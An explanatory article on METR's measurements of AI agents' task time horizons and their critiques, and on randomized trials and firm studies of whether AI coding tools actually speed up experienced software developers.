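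Critics also objected to the 50% threshold, because few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR answered that the choice barely affects the trend, since 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207. That defends the trend well, but it doesn't make the agents more usable. Kwa conceded that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

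The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate such horizons without all those tasks. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at one hour, a quarter of the time at two hours and about 6% of the time at four hours. METR's curve gave 23% at four hours. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 52 seconds for this agent.

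Ord's model also assumes that errors compound, but over minutes of human work instead of steps. METR's data can't show whether this is why agents fail at long tasks. Errors may pile up, or long tasks may contain harder steps from the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that records of whether each run succeeded can separate the two explanations only in special cases. Because short and long tasks are different tasks, researchers also need to know where in a run the agent first went wrong.

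### Who were the humans?

METR's timings of human contractors also have weaknesses. The contractors were skilled, but Kwa noted that top engineers would have been faster. METR also left failed attempts out of its averages, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours.

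ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these problems in mind in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

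METR itself makes roughly this defence. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. The defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that most of the longest tasks had no human timings. Those tasks matter most for judging the newest models.

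### From one hour to "unreliable above 16 hours"

Progress in 2025 was faster than the headline trend. In August, after GPT-5 came out, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the year's doubling time was about 135 days. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then, so he treated GPT-5's result as evidence against a sudden leap. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5 with the *AI 2027* scenario, and one noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, whereas the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of the year.

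In January 2026 METR revised its test. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though it had human timings for only five of those 31. The estimates for four leading models changed as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
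| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but its estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thought part of the change came from the new mix of tasks. The seven-month figure was still correct for the whole period but was a poor guide to the recent pace.

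Then the test began to run out of hard tasks. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 and a half hours, and in early March it corrected a mistake in its calculations. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figure that week as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she already considered that much too low. But METR's February estimate of the model's 80% horizon was about an hour. The gap between the two horizons was far wider than the four- to sixfold gap in the original paper, so the model could sometimes finish very long tasks but failed at many short ones.

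In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

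### Judgment, and work inside the companies

METR replaced the old test on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These two exercises are too few to show how good AI judgment is, but they cover the kind of work that the original chart left out.

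A day later, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models, so Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models at 80% success, his estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported from its own work and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, his method gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

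Naam lists three replies from critics: the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that released data, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, no model could reach 80% on them. The choice of humans may also explain some of the gap, because a company's engineers know their own code, while METR's contractors did not know the code they worked on.

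These replies are better at explaining why the companies' horizons are short than why they grew slowly. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and impossible tasks or fast engineers should have affected both months about equally. This slow growth is a more serious challenge to METR than the 12-minute figure, because METR has always defended the slope of its line more firmly than any single point on it. But Naam's comparison covers four months at one company, while METR's trend covers more than six years.

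## Why did METR find that AI tools slowed experienced developers, and how was the result read?

METR already had evidence in 2025 that success on its test tasks might not carry over to everyday work. On 10 July 2025, it published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own projects when they could use AI tools. The programmers had expected the tools to save them time, and after finishing they still believed the tools had done so.

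### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

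The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working time and submitted the finished code to the project's usual reviewers. METR paid them $150 an hour.

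METR fixed the tasks before the coin flip to avoid a weakness in earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code. Laboratory studies had timed fixed but artificial tasks. In one, programmers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster.

METR defined the effect of AI as

S = E[completion time with AI allowed] / E[completion time with AI disallowed] − 1

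where E stands for the expected, or average, time. An S of −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means that they take twice as long.

By chance, the coin flips gave the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw average times differed by 34%. To correct for difficulty, METR fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

*T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the forecast time without AI, and ε is random variation. For two tasks with the same forecast, allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β, so S = e^β − 1. METR estimated S at 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

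Here is what each figure would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI:

| | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The developers were wrong about whether AI would help, but their forecasts were otherwise decent. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6 in both groups, so the developers could tell a long job from a short one.

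### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing about every ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more. One developer said he used Twitter while he waited. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time (13 minutes of a task lasting 2 hours 23 minutes), and waiting took 4% (6 minutes).

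Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six. The trial was too small to test each cause properly, so these findings are suggestive at best.

Two of the five supported causes were the size and complexity of the codebases and the developers' expertise. Developers reported that the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. The slowdown was also greater on the kinds of task they knew best. One said that in a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using a tool for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours.

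A third cause was knowledge that nobody had written down. A maintainer may remember that an odd-looking line keeps an old version working, but the AI doesn't have that information. The fourth was the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the result away and wrote the code himself.

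The remaining cause, over-optimism, helps explain why developers kept using AI when they were free to stop. They didn't notice that it was slowing them down. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but METR counted this explanation among the unclear causes.

METR found evidence against attributing the slowdown to cheating, abandoned tasks, an unfamiliar editor, outdated models or its own choices of measure and statistical method. For example, developers might have misreported their hours, but on the tasks with recordings, METR found a 25% slowdown using the recordings' length and 24% using the developers' own reports.

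### Too few developers, too new to Cursor?

Sixteen developers is a small sample. But METR assigned each task by coin flip, so fast and slow developers worked under both conditions, and the result could not come from a few slow developers all landing in the AI group. The small sample matters more for claims about programmers in general. METR did not choose the 16 at random, and when it allowed for chance in who took part, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. Since the original interval began at only 2%, a slowdown in this setting is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence for a gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is much stronger.

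Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, made the most serious objection on X. He called METR's analysis "wildly misleading" because only one of the 16 developers had more than a week's experience with Cursor, and that developer had worked faster with AI. Shear thought the study had measured people learning a new tool. David Rein, who co-wrote the study, replied that 14 of the 16 had used language models for at least ten hours, and half of those for hundreds of hours. They disagreed about whether skill with a chatbot carries over to Cursor, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*.

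In METR's data, developers who had used Cursor before the study, 44% of the group, slowed down about as much as the rest. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. If the learning curve were steep, some improvement should have appeared by then.

The experienced developer Shear cited also turned out to be weaker evidence than he seemed. After the paper came out, a second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding him moved the estimate for highly experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no effect. Two people are too few to establish whether much more practice would produce a speedup, and METR accepts that it might.

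The complaint about old tools was a fair warning against applying the result to newer ones, but it was a weak criticism of the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models available when the developers did most of the work, in February and March. By July they could have used Claude Opus 4 and the full release of Claude Code. METR had put "Early-2025" in the paper's title for this reason.

Mowshowitz also pointed to the hourly pay, which gave developers little reason to hurry while the AI worked. METR paid this way in both conditions, but only the AI tasks made developers wait for output, so hourly pay may explain some of the extra idle time.

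### Telling people about it

METR opened its thread on X by reporting that developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. In later posts, METR said that the setting did not represent all software engineering and that future models might do better. It also warned against asking an AI company's employees how much AI speeds up their research, a practice with consequences for safety. Since the trial's developers had misjudged their own speed, employees might also miss a real acceleration or report one that wasn't happening.

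People who already doubted AI coding were pleased. One developer, in a blog post that borrowed the paper's title, reported "plenty of 'I told you so'" and said the finding contradicted a month of personal experience. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI greatly helps most programmers, wrote that "the haters were right", at least about the headline. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the result had led him to expect very advanced AI somewhat later. Sean Goedecke, who often complains about AI research on his blog, titled his post *METR's AI productivity study is really good*.

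METR had studied experts working on mature code, and said its findings were consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code, so it was a mistake to treat the result as proof that AI coding fails. Some of the study's critics also overlooked this limit on its scope. The veteran open-source developer Eric Raymond called the study "completely ridiculous", then suggested that AI is better at starting new projects than at improving large existing ones, which is close to METR's own explanation.

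Fortune described task times "ballooning" and discussed why AI was slowing "some workers", a wider group than METR had tested. It also quoted a participant, Philipp Burckhardt, who liked to believe his productivity had not suffered but conceded that AI might have "hampered" his efforts.

Another participant, Quentin Anthony, had the best result of the 16, working 38% faster with AI. Anthony thought others had done badly because they kept prompting the AI in the hope of a complete solution, got distracted while waiting, or used models for tasks the models were bad at. This account is useful as advice and fits the recordings, but it is weaker as an explanation of the average, since with about 15 tasks per developer, someone was likely to come out well ahead partly by luck.

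In August METR published an essay on how it had chosen the title of its main chart. Staff thought people might share the chart widely and many would read nothing else. They considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", a finding that had stronger statistical support and that they thought was more likely to hold elsewhere. But they trusted their measurement of the slowdown and felt that a softer title would not do it justice, particularly since the result was awkward for METR's own time-horizon work. They started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as they could about who the developers were, the size of the projects and the number of tasks measured.

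METR was right to publish a result it hadn't expected, but its less certain finding became the one people repeated. "AI makes programmers slower" is shorter than any accurate summary, and people posting about a chart can leave out its caveats even when they are in the title.

### How both METR studies can be right

According to METR's chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete hour-long software tasks about half the time. In the trial, the same model was among the tools that did not save experienced developers time on tasks of similar length. The chart's tasks were mostly self-contained and scored automatically, while code in the trial had to satisfy a project's maintainers.

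*Research Update* (METR, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, roughly in line with METR's time-horizon chart. METR staff examined 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to use. The four that passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. Staff estimated that those four would take 26 minutes each to fix.

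These figures give a rough idea of why an able agent may not help an expert. Suppose a developer needs *T* minutes to do a task alone. The agent produces working code with probability *p*, and the developer then spends *f* minutes fixing it. If the agent fails, the developer starts again. Prompting, waiting and checking take *c* minutes either way. Trying the agent saves time on average only if

c < p(T − f)

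With *p* = 0.38, *T* = 78 and *f* = 26, the developer can spend about 20 minutes prompting the agent and checking its work before it stops saving time. A badly written prompt and a careful read of the result could use that up. A newcomer who needs five times as long for everything would have about 100 minutes. The chart's human times came mostly from people who didn't know the code, while the trial's came from people who knew it very well, so the same agent can look valuable in one study and useless in the other.

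The calculation makes the slowdown plausible but doesn't fully predict it. Staff estimated that repairs would take an average of 42 minutes across all 15 attempts, including the failures, which is still less than the 78 minutes of work from scratch. But they made these estimates by comparing the AI's code with the finished human version, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have.

Later work with project maintainers supported the general point. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic scoring. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only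 68% of human changes that the projects had adopted. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so the study shows that test scores overstate how useful agents are, but not that agents could never meet the maintainers' standard.

### The experiment that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then agents such as Claude Code had spread, and in February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

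The results pointed towards a speedup. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). At the returning group's rate, a two-hour task would take 1 hour 38 minutes, which is almost exactly the speedup the original developers had wrongly believed they were getting a year earlier. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

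Selection effects probably made the speedup look smaller than it was. Developers who depended most on AI did not take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they left out some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

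METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that developers strongly preferred working with AI, but they don't establish that it made them faster, because the first trial had found that developers can prefer a tool that slows them down.

Surveys avoid having to recruit people to work without AI, but they depend on self-reports, which the first trial had found unreliable. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The estimates can differ because a person may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might not have bothered to build it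 without AI.

METR gave several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. Respondents also recalled that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, when the trial's developers were working more slowly with it. The two groups were answering different questions, but the trial's developers had also remembered a gain from that spring.

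### More code, but not much more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The data covered 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished jobs did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

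Chen and Stratton, both at Harvard, trace the difference to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before the firm uses it. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. If that holds, agents moved some of the work from the person writing the code to the person checking it.

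Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, similarly found that the gains from AI shrink between writing software and releasing it. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for the remaining human work, so faster coding adds little until people can also review, test and release the code faster. Some of this may have changed, since Chen and Stratton's records stop in March 2026 and the agents released since then are considerably better.
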